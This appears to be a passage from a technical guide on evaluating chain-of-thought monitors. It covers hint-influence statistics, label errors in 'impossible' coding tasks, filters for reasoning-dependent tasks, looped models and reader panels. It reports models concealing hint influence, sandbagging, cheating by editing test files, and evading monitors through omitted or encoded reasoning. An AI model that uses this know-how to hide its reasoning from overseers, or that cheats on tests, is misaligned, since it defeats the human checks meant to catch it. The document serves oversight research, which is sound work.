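| Process | Which steps did the model take? | A correct answer to a problem with few known solutions | Any measure of false alarms |
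| Outcome (outcome-property) | Does the output have some property, such as cheating on tests? | A program or grader that checks the output | Accuracy, if the check is only a rule of thumb |

### Did the hint change the answer?

To test whether an addition to a prompt influences a model's answers, researchers ask the same question many times with and without it. The addition can be a plain hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A, or something subtler. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on questions such as tax policy after showing them emails or browsing history from which the models could infer the user's views.

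If the hinted answer becomes more common, the hint had an effect. But the model would have given some of those answers anyway. Suppose it chooses option B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with a hint towards B. Out of 100 answers with the hint, 60 are B. Only about 30 would have been B without it, so the hint must have caused at least 30 of the 60. In general,

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

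where p₁ is the share of answers that match the hint when it is present and p₀ is the share when it is absent. Here the attributable fraction is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the excess fraction, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

The attributable fraction is a minimum because a hint may steer the model away from B in some runs and towards B in others, and the comparison shows only the net change. A hint can also influence an answer without changing it. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model always makes the right diagnosis when given a certain laboratory value and makes it half the time without that value. The attributable fraction is 0.5, but the model may be relying on the laboratory value every time it is given.

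Nobody can say which of the 60 answers the hint caused. Bürger and colleagues explain that rerunning the model without the hint to see whether its answer changes doesn't settle this, because a model picks its words partly at random and its answer can change by chance. Fixing the random seed, or always taking the most likely word, doesn't solve the problem, because removing the hint slightly alters the probabilities of later words and the two traces soon diverge. Two runs with different seeds could even produce identical traces with the hint but different answers without it, so identical traces would get opposite labels.

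### Scoring without labels for single answers

Researchers can still score the monitor on the whole group of answers. If the hint caused at least half of the B answers, a good monitor should flag at least half of them. The adjusted detection rate is the share it flags divided by the attributable fraction, capped at 1. With an attributable fraction of 0.5, a monitor that flags 20% of the B answers scores 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

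This can overstate the monitor's performance, because the monitor gets a full score for flagging any 30 of the 60 answers, including ones the model would have given without the hint. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the adjusted rate is only an upper limit on how often the monitor detects answers that the hint caused. In the example, the monitor flags 12 answers. If the hint caused 30 of the 60 answers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the flags fall on those 30, to 12/30, or 0.4, if all of them do. The experiment can't show where in that range the true rate lies.

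They also derive a lower limit. Write f for the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and R for the attributable fraction. Then

(f + R − 1) / R ≤ true detection rate ≤ f / R

with the lower limit never below 0 and the upper limit never above 1. A monitor that flags 48 of the 60 answers gets a perfect adjusted score. But 30 of its flags could be on answers that the hint didn't cause, which leaves 18 of the 30 that it did, so the true rate could be as low as 0.6. More samples won't close this gap. It closes only when p₀ is zero, because the hint must then have caused every hinted answer. The best hints therefore point to an answer that the model would almost never give by itself.

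The gap can affect conclusions. Fu and colleagues trained three models to be more open about what influenced them, and scored each with both limits. Averaged over twelve tasks, the score based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the score based on the lower limit rose in 26. But the two scores could disagree on a single task. For one small Qwen model on logic questions with a suggested answer, the upper score rose by about 12 points and the lower one fell by about 6.

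The score also depends on what the monitor has to find before it flags an answer. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' medical questions, the prompt named a wrong option and added, for example, that most colleagues believed it was correct. The monitor was told to report no influence if the model chose its answer for clinical reasons and mentioned its colleagues' opinion only as a final check. Bürger and colleagues likewise distinguish using a detail from mentioning it, because models often restate everything about a patient before reasoning. A looser rule would flag more answers and give a higher detection rate on the same traces.

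### Weak hints and small samples

A weak hint makes the test too easy. If it raises the frequency of the hinted answer from 30% to 31%, the attributable fraction is 1/31, so a monitor that flags just over 3% of the hinted answers gets a perfect score. An apparent effect may also be due to chance. OpenAI's standard is 30 answers with the hint and 30 without. With samples of that size, a hint that does nothing will seem to have a positive effect on about half of all questions.

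Guan and colleagues deal with this by splitting the answers. They use a random 60%, 18 from each group, to decide whether the hint had an effect, and keep a question only if the estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. They calculate the score from the remaining 12 in each group, because using the same answers for both purposes would favour questions on which luck had exaggerated the effect. They don't report a result when fewer than 10% of the questions pass.

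The new filter removed one misleading result. Late in a training run, the monitor's score on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) appeared to fall, which might have meant that the model was learning to hide what it was doing. The average effect of the prompt had fallen towards zero at the same time. The researchers read the samples and found that many of the model's wrong answers were not the ones the prompt had suggested, so the model was probably just making mistakes. Under the new filter, too few questions pass after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score.

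But the filter also discards many questions on which the hint did matter. With 18 answers in each group, a rise from 30% to 60% would have to exceed a threshold of about 31 points, so a hint as strong as the one in the example would fail roughly half the time.

Outside researchers ran the released tests in 2026 and found that few questions remained after filtering. They used three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and repeated the filtering on 100 random resamplings of the answers. The ranges below cover the three models.

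| Question set | Questions | Average share that passed | Questions that never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 19–24% | 54–62 |
| GPQA | 445 | 16–17% | 252–289 |
| MATH | 500 | 3–5% | 437–461 |

The MATH results fall below OpenAI's own reporting threshold, and an AIME score would be based on about 20 questions. The questions would also differ between models, because a hint that changes one model's answer may not change another's. Stronger hints would keep more questions in each model's set, but they wouldn't make the sets match.

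### Where are the innocent cases?

A monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so an evaluator also wants the true-negative rate, the share of innocent cases the monitor does not flag. OpenAI's g-mean² score combines both rates. For influence tests, the innocent cases are answers to the prompt without the hint, and answers to the prompt with the hint that differ from the hinted answer.

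Bürger and colleagues doubt both sources. A hint towards B may have influenced even a model that answered C, for instance by making it suspicious of B and so pushing it towards C. When the prompt contains no hint, the monitor can get the right result just by noticing that the trace never mentions one. Consistent with this second objection, Fu and colleagues found that the true-negative rate without the hint varied so little between versions of their models that they left it out of their main scores.

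The answers that match the hint can't supply innocent cases either, because nobody knows which of them the hint didn't influence. Bürger and colleagues therefore report only detection. They accept that a model could get a perfect score by describing every detail in the prompt as influential, and they rely on manual checks to make sure their judge doesn't find influence too readily.

### Which steps did the model take?

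Process tests use problems that have only a few possible solutions. For example, a model might be asked how many steps it takes to get from 22 to 1 if each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one. The sequence runs 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and so on, and the answer is 15. A model that answers 15 has presumably worked through those numbers, and the monitor's job is to find them in the trace. For harder problems, experts list the theorems or intermediate results that any valid solution must use.

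A correct answer serves as the label, so a trace that ends in a wrong answer has no label. A model that answers 14 may have followed the right sequence and miscounted, or it may have done something else, so an evaluator can't treat the trace as a case in which the model did not take the listed steps. This leaves no negative cases from which to calculate a true-negative rate. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applied six of OpenAI's tests to twelve models, gives only the detection rate for process tests, and a monitor that answered yes to every trace would score 100% on that measure.

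The lists of solutions can also be incomplete. If a model finds a valid method that the experts missed and explains it clearly, the monitor won't find any of the listed steps, and the trace will count as a failure. Stronger models are more likely to find such methods, so they could lose points for being inventive. If a model instead remembers the answer or guesses it correctly, the label will include steps that the model never took.

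Experts have to spend time listing solutions for benchmarks such as AIME and GPQA. Researchers can avoid this by generating problems automatically, as with the number sequence, but then the test covers only tasks simple enough for a program to produce along with their solutions.

### Did the model cheat?

In an outcome test, the monitor predicts a property that an evaluator can check in the model's output or actions. In a simple case, the task lacks information that the model needs. The monitor reads the trace and predicts whether the model will admit this or pretend to have finished, and a grader then labels the final answer. In SHADE-Arena, the model gets an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, and the evaluators check whether it completed the harmful one.

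Outcome tests have two advantages. They give each response its own label, and they label innocent cases as well as guilty ones. The outside researchers who ran the released tests argue that only outcome tests measure how useful a monitor is for catching misbehaviour. In their view, influence tests measure at best how well a model reports the factors behind its answer, and process tests measure at best how fully it spells out its steps. Bürger and colleagues give a reason to keep influence tests. When a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers are harmless in themselves. The concern is why the model gave them, which an outcome test can't establish from the answers alone.

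The main weakness of outcome tests is that a flawed check can produce wrong labels. In OpenAI's "impossible" coding tasks, for example, a model is labelled as having "cheated" if its program passes every test, because passing should be possible only by cheating, such as by editing the tests. To make the tasks impossible, OpenAI's researchers took a known solution and set a limit on length or running time far below what that solution needed. The length limit was normally between a fifth and a fifteenth of the original solution's length.

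This assumes that the known solution is close to the best possible, but people often write code to be readable rather than short. In one task, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model the outside researchers tested, solved it honestly in 93 characters. Across all the tasks, it passed every test in 4% to 19% of its attempts.

| Limit | Attempts | Passed every test |
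|---|---|---|
| Length | 250 | 24 (9.6%) |
| Length, anti-cheat version | 250 | 10 (4.0%) |
| Running time | 125 | 24 (19.2%) |
| Running time, anti-cheat version | 125 | 14 (11.2%) |

The anti-cheat versions tell the model not to change the tests and set even tighter limits. Some of the passes involved cheating, so these pass rates are not error rates. One of the researchers read every passing attempt to find out which ones involved cheating. In the anti-cheat version of the running-time tasks, all 14 passes were honest solutions, so every "cheated" label in that group was wrong.

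Tighter limits reduce this error but cause another. In one task the limit was 20 characters, but the known solution was 456 characters long. The model concluded that the limit must be a typo, changed it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a working program. The researchers lean towards calling this cheating, but they found some of the model's arguments fairly convincing. A good assistant would also have told the user that the limit was impossible and asked what to do, but the task gave the model no way to do so.

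How an evaluator classifies such cases strongly affects the score. The researchers first counted every pass as cheating, as the released test does, then only genuine hacks, and finally only hacks without a good reason. With the same traces and monitor verdicts, moving from the broadest definition to the narrowest raised the monitor's score by about 17 percentage points on both versions of the length tasks.

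OpenAI found similar problems in its own results. Staff read the cases that the monitor had missed on a test of whether GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation before risky actions. Most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Sometimes the two differed on which file operation needed approval, and sometimes the user gave approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see.

On the impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found more false alarms for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because its traces described hacks that it tried and then reversed. The final program was clean, so the label was "innocent", but a monitor that flagged the trace had arguably detected something important. The flag is an error only if the evaluator wants to catch completed hacks and not attempts, and the instructions for the monitor and the grader need to match on this point.

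Each label error matters more when there are few positive cases. OpenAI will report an outcome result with as few as three positive cases. With only three, the detection rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and one wrong label could change it by about 33 percentage points.

### Checking the labels by hand

An evaluator can find most of these problems by reading a sample of the responses before trusting the score. A reasonable procedure for an outcome test is:

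1. Sort the responses into four groups, according to whether the label is "cheated" or "innocent" and whether the monitor flagged them. Draw a random sample from every group. Reading only the disagreements would miss errors that the grader and the monitor share, such as an odd-looking but honest program that both call cheating.
2. Have a person label each sampled response from the task, the model's actions and its output, without seeing the trace or either verdict. Allow "unclear" as a label.
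3. Open the trace and find the reason for each mismatch. The label may be wrong, the monitor may have lacked information, the monitor and the grader may have been answering different questions, or the monitor may really have failed.
4. Recalculate the score with the corrected labels, weighting each group by its full size. Do this twice, counting the unclear cases first as cheating and then as innocent.

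Suppose the grader labels 20 responses as cheating, but 5 of them are honest. The monitor flags 12 of the 15 real cheats and none of the honest responses. Its detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, with the original labels and 12/15, or 80%, with the corrected ones.

The procedure needs changes for the other targets. In a process test, a person should read the correct solutions in which the monitor found none of the listed steps, and add any valid new method to the list. In an influence test, a person can check whether the monitor read the trace properly, but can't label individual answers any better than a program can.

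To check the model that judged their traces, Bürger and colleagues labelled ten traces from each of three datasets by hand. They assigned 498 labels in all and agreed with the judge on 93% to 95% of them. Wherever they found that a model had failed to report an influence, they also read ten random traces in which the judge had found no mention of it, and agreed with the judge every time. This second check tests the labels behind their main claim, but ten correct labels out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Sixty out of sixty would lower that limit to about 5%.

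The number of responses an evaluator should read depends on how large a difference they want to detect. If two models' scores differ by five points and correcting the labels changes either score by ten, the evaluator should fix the labels before comparing the models.

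## Choosing tasks that need the reasoning

Correct labels are of limited use if the model never needed its trace. A capable model that has to show its working for 7 × 8 may write several lines about seven groups of eight, but it would have answered 56 without them. A weaker reader can predict the answer from those lines, which shows that the model can write a clear explanation but is little evidence that the reader could follow reasoning the model depends on.

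A language model produces each token with one run through its layers, called a forward pass, and within a pass results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A short calculation fits in a single pass, but for a longer one the model has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters the first layer on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues call this the "necessity to think out loud", and it is one of their two main reasons for thinking that reasoning traces may be monitorable.

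Emmons, Jenner and colleagues developed the point in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a separate paper from the one on measuring monitorability. They distinguish traces that rationalise an answer the model could have given at once from traces that are part of the computation. They argue that every earlier experiment in which models hid what had influenced them used tasks the models could do without a trace. A model can copy a hint such as "the answer is A" without any reasoning, then write an argument for A that leaves the hint out. If the model had to reason to work out what the hint meant, its trace would contain evidence of the hint for a monitor to find.

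### The filter

Whether a model needs its trace is something an evaluator can test:

1. Let the model reason about each question, many times over, and record how often it is right.
2. Make it answer the same questions at once. With an open model, the evaluator can write "The final answer is:" on the model's behalf and read off the probability of each option.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and keep the questions with a large difference.

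The evaluator drops a question that the model gets right 90% of the time with reasoning and 85% without, but keeps one that it gets right 80% of the time with reasoning and 10% without.

In August 2025 the evaluation group METR used this filter in a replication of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues' work. It started with 546 questions from GPQA and kept the 152 on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50% better with reasoning than with an immediate answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had kept only 59 questions for Gemini 2.0 Flash. METR attributes the difference to having tried a single prompt for getting immediate answers, whereas the original team tried 20 and took the best result. The two teams also filtered with different models, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap. Still, if a team doesn't try hard enough to get correct immediate answers, the filter can keep questions that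 don't need reasoning.

An easier method is to choose tasks by how many tokens the model uses to solve them. For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose maths problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Length is an imperfect guide, because a model can write a thousand tokens about a question it could have answered immediately.

### The same task can need reasoning for one model and not another

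Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, give good reasons not to use the same list of hard tasks for every model. They tested eleven models from six families on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint towards a wrong option. Some hints named the option, while others encoded it, for example as (X + D) mod 4 with the letters numbered from A = 0. This gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, which is option C.

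Every model followed simple hints without admitting it, and did so more often than it chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With encoded hints, the largest difference was 5 points. This agrees with Emmons, Jenner and colleagues' argument, but Dhoot and Hao point out that the models may have been unable to decode the hints, or less inclined to follow hints that took work to decode.

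They then wrote five kinds of encoded hint at three levels of difficulty. For each model, they subtracted its accuracy at decoding the hints without reasoning from its accuracy with reasoning. Nearly every model could decode nearly everything with reasoning, so the differences came almost entirely from what the models could do without it. Most models needed reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all could solve small elimination puzzles without reasoning, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b could not. Within each kind of hint, the level of difficulty had little effect. A model that could add two letters without reasoning could usually also do a multiplication and an addition, and a model that couldn't multiply long numbers did no better with shorter ones.

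Models sometimes gave no answer, because they ran out of tokens or declined to commit to one, and Dhoot and Hao left those attempts out of their main results. When they counted these attempts as wrong, reasoning looked more necessary for OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, which often failed to produce an immediate answer. In one case the measured benefit of reasoning turned negative, because Gemini 3.5 Flash used all its tokens on reasoning. An evaluator should check for missing answers before concluding that a model needs its reasoning trace.

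Dhoot and Hao's most surprising result is that whether a model needed to write out its reasoning was almost unrelated to whether it disclosed using a hint. Across all the pairs of model and task, models that followed an encoded hint concealed it less than 30% of the time, even when they could have decoded it silently. So a trace that a model doesn't need isn't necessarily misleading. But the model can leave it out, and Dhoot and Hao warn that models could stop disclosing hints if developers trained them against monitors.

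### Four levels of necessity

The filter establishes that a model needs its trace to reach the answer, but the trace may still omit what a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a patient and a monitor that must tell which details influenced the diagnosis. The model may need a trace to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, but if it can take the patient's age into account in one forward pass at the end, the influence of age may not appear in the trace.

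They therefore define four levels, each including the requirements of the one before, and illustrate the levels with the diagnosis and with a model that cheats on a coding task.

| Level | Requirement | Diagnosis (monitor looks for the influence of age) | Coding (monitor looks for cheating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The model could diagnose the patient at once | The task is simple, and so is the cheat |
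| 1 | The model needs the trace to reach its answer | It must convert units first, but can add age in one pass | It must reason to discover that it can't solve the task honestly, but the cheat is simple |
| 2 | The model can't process the monitored property separately from the trace | Age subtly biases the reasoning as it goes along | Cheating affects the reasoning, but no step is devoted to it |
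| 3.m | The model must spend at least m forward passes in a row mainly on the property | It must reason about age for m passes | It must plan a complicated cheat |

The right level depends on what the reader has to predict. Level 1 is enough if the target is the final answer. But if the target is an influence or a hidden intention, a task can pass the filter even though the model has no need to mention that influence or intention.

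Bürger and colleagues score Levels 0 and 1 with the adjusted detection rate, which compares how often traces report an influence with how often it must have occurred. They treat a detail about the patient as the hint and the correct diagnosis as the hinted answer. For Level 0, they use every case in which including the detail makes the model at least 8 percentage points more likely to give the correct diagnosis. For Level 1, they use only those cases in which the model also gives that diagnosis a probability below 1% when forced to answer immediately. This excludes cases in which the model had settled on its answer before reasoning, so a low score at Level 1 can't be due to rationalisation.

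Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. That difference is large enough for the case to count at Level 0. The case also counts towards the Level 1 score if the model's immediate answer has a 0.5% probability of being correct, but not if that probability is 30%.

The 1% limit rules out most ordinary multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. Bürger and colleagues needed hard problems with many possible answers, and chose three:

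- Thyroid Disease, with ten possible diagnoses and 22 details about each patient
- DDXPlus, with 48 possible diagnoses and a transcript of an interview with the patient
- Olympic Athletes, in which the model works out which of 14 sports an athlete competes in from details such as height, weight and country

As a check, they added ordinary questions with a hint that a model can follow without reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 4 models, the larger of which has 31 billion parameters.

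### What the traces left out

The main results are for Qwen3-8B. On the thyroid cases that passed the Level 1 test, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and the record entry "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included any mention of either influence, and both scores were close to zero. On DDXPlus, the scores for sex and age were also far below 1. The scores for a family history of anaemia in DDXPlus and the host city in the Olympic data were below 1 too, but neither result was statistically significant.

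Results on the hinted questions were mostly as expected. Qwen3-8B's traces concealed the influence of hints at Level 0, and it had no Level 1 score because it could copy an answer without a trace. But Qwen3-4B and the smaller Gemma model did have Level 1 scores on these questions, so they must have given some hinted answers only after reasoning. Those scores were below 1, so rationalisation may not explain every failure, even on the kind of test for which Emmons, Jenner and colleagues proposed it.

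As METR's experience shows, the result of the 1% test can depend on the prompt used to get the immediate answer. Bürger and colleagues used one fixed phrase, and a better prompt might have raised some of the probabilities above 1%. This seems unlikely to undo the results for sex and thyroxine, which hold across many patients, but some of the traces they class as necessary may not have been necessary.

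They also tested whether these two influences reach Level 2, using one thyroid diagnosis. The test starts with a trace that the model wrote without knowing the patient's sex. They stop the trace at 20 evenly spaced points, make the model answer at each one, and find the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changes. They then add the patient's sex to the prompt while keeping the trace, and the model's internal record of it, unchanged. If the model could take sex into account in a last step, this late addition would shift the answer about as much as including the patient's sex from the start.

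It had about 7% of the full effect, and the query on thyroxine had about 14%. Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, even though it wasn't stated there. Another possible explanation is that the frozen trace already favoured a particular answer and outweighed any late evidence. Using the earliest settled point reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Bürger and colleagues don't know why the traces omit these details. A detail may slightly bias many steps, the model may reason about it internally without writing anything down, or the model may use it without comment, for example by comparing a laboratory value with the normal range for women. The last kind of omission seems fairly harmless, and a doctor's notes might contain the same gap. But the experiment can't distinguish it from the others, and in all three cases a reader trying to find out whether sex had affected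 a diagnosis would miss the effect.

Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that traces become monitorable at Level 3.m if m is large enough, provided that developers have not trained directly against the monitor, the model lacks strong control over what it writes, and the reasoning is legible. They think that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues' experiments, in which monitors did very well, probably reached this level, but nobody has measured this or said how large m must be. Bürger and colleagues' own tests, at Levels 1 and 2, cover only influences, and they used harmless tasks and fairly small models. Even these tests took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, because each probability required thousands of traces. It is still unknown whether cheating or sabotage by a leading model would reach Level 3.m.

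### A shrinking pool of tasks

As models improve, they can do more without written reasoning, and fewer tasks pass the filter. One way to track this is to measure a model's time horizon without written reasoning, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time when it has to answer at once. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra's horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that it had limited time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

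*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), by another group of researchers, reached a similar figure with a less reliable method. The researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them without reasoning. Because so few problems were too hard for the model, the usual curve gave an implausible horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer problems, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that the data didn't justify assuming total failure, and concluded only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

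The accuracy figures behind the estimate are more useful to someone choosing tasks. These are the percentages of questions that each model got right without reasoning:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28 | 92 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
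| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

GPQA has been a standard source of hard questions for these tests. On the 188 questions from its Diamond subset, Astra got only about 20 wrong without reasoning, so an evaluator could keep very few of them. Grid puzzles would still supply plenty of problems, but they don't much resemble the work that monitors are meant to watch. Evaluators could instead write longer problems, but these cost more to make and run, and they produce longer traces for the weaker model to read.

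Immediate answers may understate what a model can do without its reasoning. The researchers put a string of counting numbers into the prompt before Astra answered. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. With 500 numbers, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on competition maths and about 4 on GPQA Diamond, but fell on one test of strategic reasoning.

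The filter can therefore pass tasks that don't need the reasoning, because a model may do better with a trace just by having the extra tokens, whatever the words are. A stricter test would compare the real trace with meaningless filler of the same length, and count the reasoning as necessary only if the filler helps much less.

### Looped models

Changes in model design could further shrink the pool of tasks that need written reasoning. A looped model sends each token through the same layers more than once before it produces the next one. This extra computation per token could reduce the need to write steps down. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra parameters.

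The news site The Information reported in September 2026 that Astra is built this way. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the report when Raschka (2026) wrote *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and hidden reasoning*, but he thinks it is probably true. He doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter traces, since a more capable model also makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

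*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that total depth is what matters for the filter. A 32-layer model run twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. The post cites an estimate that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. Its author isn't very confident in the figure and expects loops to help less than new layers would.

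Looping does differ in that a developer may be able to raise the number of loops after training. Huginn, a research model, trained with up to 32 loops and ran with 64. Larger looped models have so far typically used only two or four, perhaps because extra loops are a poor use of computing power at that size.

Direct evidence on monitorability is thin. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, took two small looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, and ran each with four loops (the default), six and eight. The models did eight kinds of task in which the prompt contained a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and a monitor judged whether the trace admitted relying on it. In stress tests, which discourage the model from revealing the cue, more loops lowered the scores on three of the eight. These are the figures for Ouro-1.4B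 in one of the two stress tests:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks the scores hardly changed. Task difficulty, the models' success rates and trace length did not explain the falls. In the examples that Wang and colleagues read, the models with more loops tended either to use the user's guess to check their own work or not to mention it. The sample is small, with 50 logic questions before filtering and four attempts at each, so the exact sizes of the falls are uncertain.

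Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without stress tests, its average score was 81%, compared with 67% to 77% for the others. This is evidence against the idea that a looped model must be less monitorable, but it doesn't show that looping helps, because the models differ in many other ways.

Theoretical work suggests that deeper designs could leave steps out of the written reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a looped model that writes one token for several consecutive steps and keeps the steps in between in its internal state. A weaker model reading those tokens would see only every fifth or tenth step and would have to work out the rest. Ordinary training doesn't supervise the hidden steps, so reasoning this way may be hard for a model to learn.

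Some looped designs also let early layers read what later layers computed for previous tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) points out that long reasoning in such a model would still need tokens for room to compute, but would not have to pass through their text. Because the model would fail without its trace, it would pass the ordinary filter even if the trace were filler.

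### What hard tasks leave out

Monitors also have to work on tasks that need little reasoning, so testing only on tasks that need it can overstate how well a monitor works. OpenAI suggests in its system card for Astra that the risk of the model evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which the filter removes. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating on tasks that need reasoning and 40% on the rest. If a fifth of all cheating happens on the first group, the monitor catches 50% of the total (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%), but a test on that group alone would give 90%.

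Dhoot and Hao defend hard tasks on the grounds that they are the ones that matter if the dangerous things AI systems might do lie at the edge of their abilities. The coding example from Bürger and colleagues shows the limit of this defence, since a very hard task can include very easy cheating. It is better to apply the filter to the misbehaviour as well as to the task. An evaluator could let the model reason about the coding problem, stop it before it first considers cheating, make it finish immediately, and see whether it cheats anyway.

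The filter also removes questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning. Some of the model's most confused traces will come from these questions, so the remaining traces are probably easier to follow, on average, than its traces on hard problems.

Filtering also distorts comparisons between models, because a stronger model's filtered set will contain harder problems. The same distortion occurs when each model is scored only on the problems it solved. Using only the questions that pass the filter for every model avoids this, but those questions must be hard enough that the strongest model needs to reason and easy enough that the weakest model can solve them. There may be almost no such questions for two models that differ in ability as much as Astra and Qwen3-8B.

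The filter is still worth using, because without it a good score may reflect only well-written rationalisations. It makes sense to report the reader's score on all the tasks and on the filtered ones, along with the share of tasks that passed. Suppose the reader scores as well on filtered tasks with a new model as with its predecessor, but half as many tasks pass. The new model's written reasoning is then no harder to read, but the model depends on it less often.

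## Choosing the reader and the strength gap

Even on a task that needs the reasoning, a low score can come from an unclear trace or an incapable reader. The evaluator can tell which by giving the same reader control traces that people have checked and found easy to follow. These should cover questions of the same difficulty and be about as long, because a reader that can follow ten lines may be unable to follow ten thousand words. If the reader does well on the controls and badly on the traces under test, the problem is in the traces. If it does badly on both, its score is not evidence about the traces.

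Roytburg and colleagues ran a similar check. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro put one mistake into each of a set of correct traces and carry it through to a wrong answer. Three small readers then judged whether each trace was correct. Each figure below is the average of the share of wrong traces that the reader rejected and the share of correct traces that it accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

| Reader | MATH | GPQA | LSAT |
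|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 86.5% | 56.9% | 64.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85.2% | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 52.2% | 55.9% |

Phi-3-Mini and OLMo can check maths, but Llama did worse than guessing on MATH, although without a trace it solves about as many of the problems as Phi-3-Mini. Evaluators should therefore test reading ability directly instead of inferring it from how well the reader solves problems. None of the three models can check graduate-level science much better than chance, so a low score there doesn't measure how clear a model's traces are.

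The controls also need to use the same target, because a reader may predict one thing well from a text and not another. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) encoded traces with Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. Readers could still predict the answers from the numbers, but they became much worse at spotting remarks about being tested that the researchers had planted in the traces.

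An evaluator can use the same cipher to calibrate a reader. When Anwar and colleagues also wrote the numbers out as words and encoded a growing share of the text, the benefit to the reader fell gradually to zero. If a reader's score doesn't fall when the evaluator garbles clear traces this way, the score isn't measuring legibility.

### A panel of readers

A panel of readers gives more information than a single one. The evaluator ranks the readers by their scores on the control traces and plots each one's gain on the traces under test against its strength. Suppose four readers achieve these shares of the possible gain:

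| Reader | Control traces | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 4 (strongest) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Model A's traces are about as clear as the controls, and reader 1 does badly on them because it is a weak reader. Only strong readers can use Model B's traces, probably because the traces leave out steps that a strong reader can fill in. Model C's curve is flat and low, even though readers 3 and 4 are clearly competent. Its traces may be written in a private language, or they may not contain the real reasoning.

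A curve can also be high for every reader, even the weakest. The traces may be very clear, or they may state the answer, so the evaluator should repeat the test with the answers removed.

A rising curve is the hardest to interpret because stronger readers may simply know more, as they did in the MMLU-Pro tests by Cheng and colleagues. On ZebraLogic puzzles, the same four readers had similarly low scores when they had to answer immediately, and separated only as the traces began to fill in the solution. Since they all read the same traces, some were better than others at using them. Plotting each reader's improvement over its score without a trace removes most of the difference between readers on MMLU-Pro but keeps the difference on ZebraLogic.

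### Do readers agree on which model is clearest?

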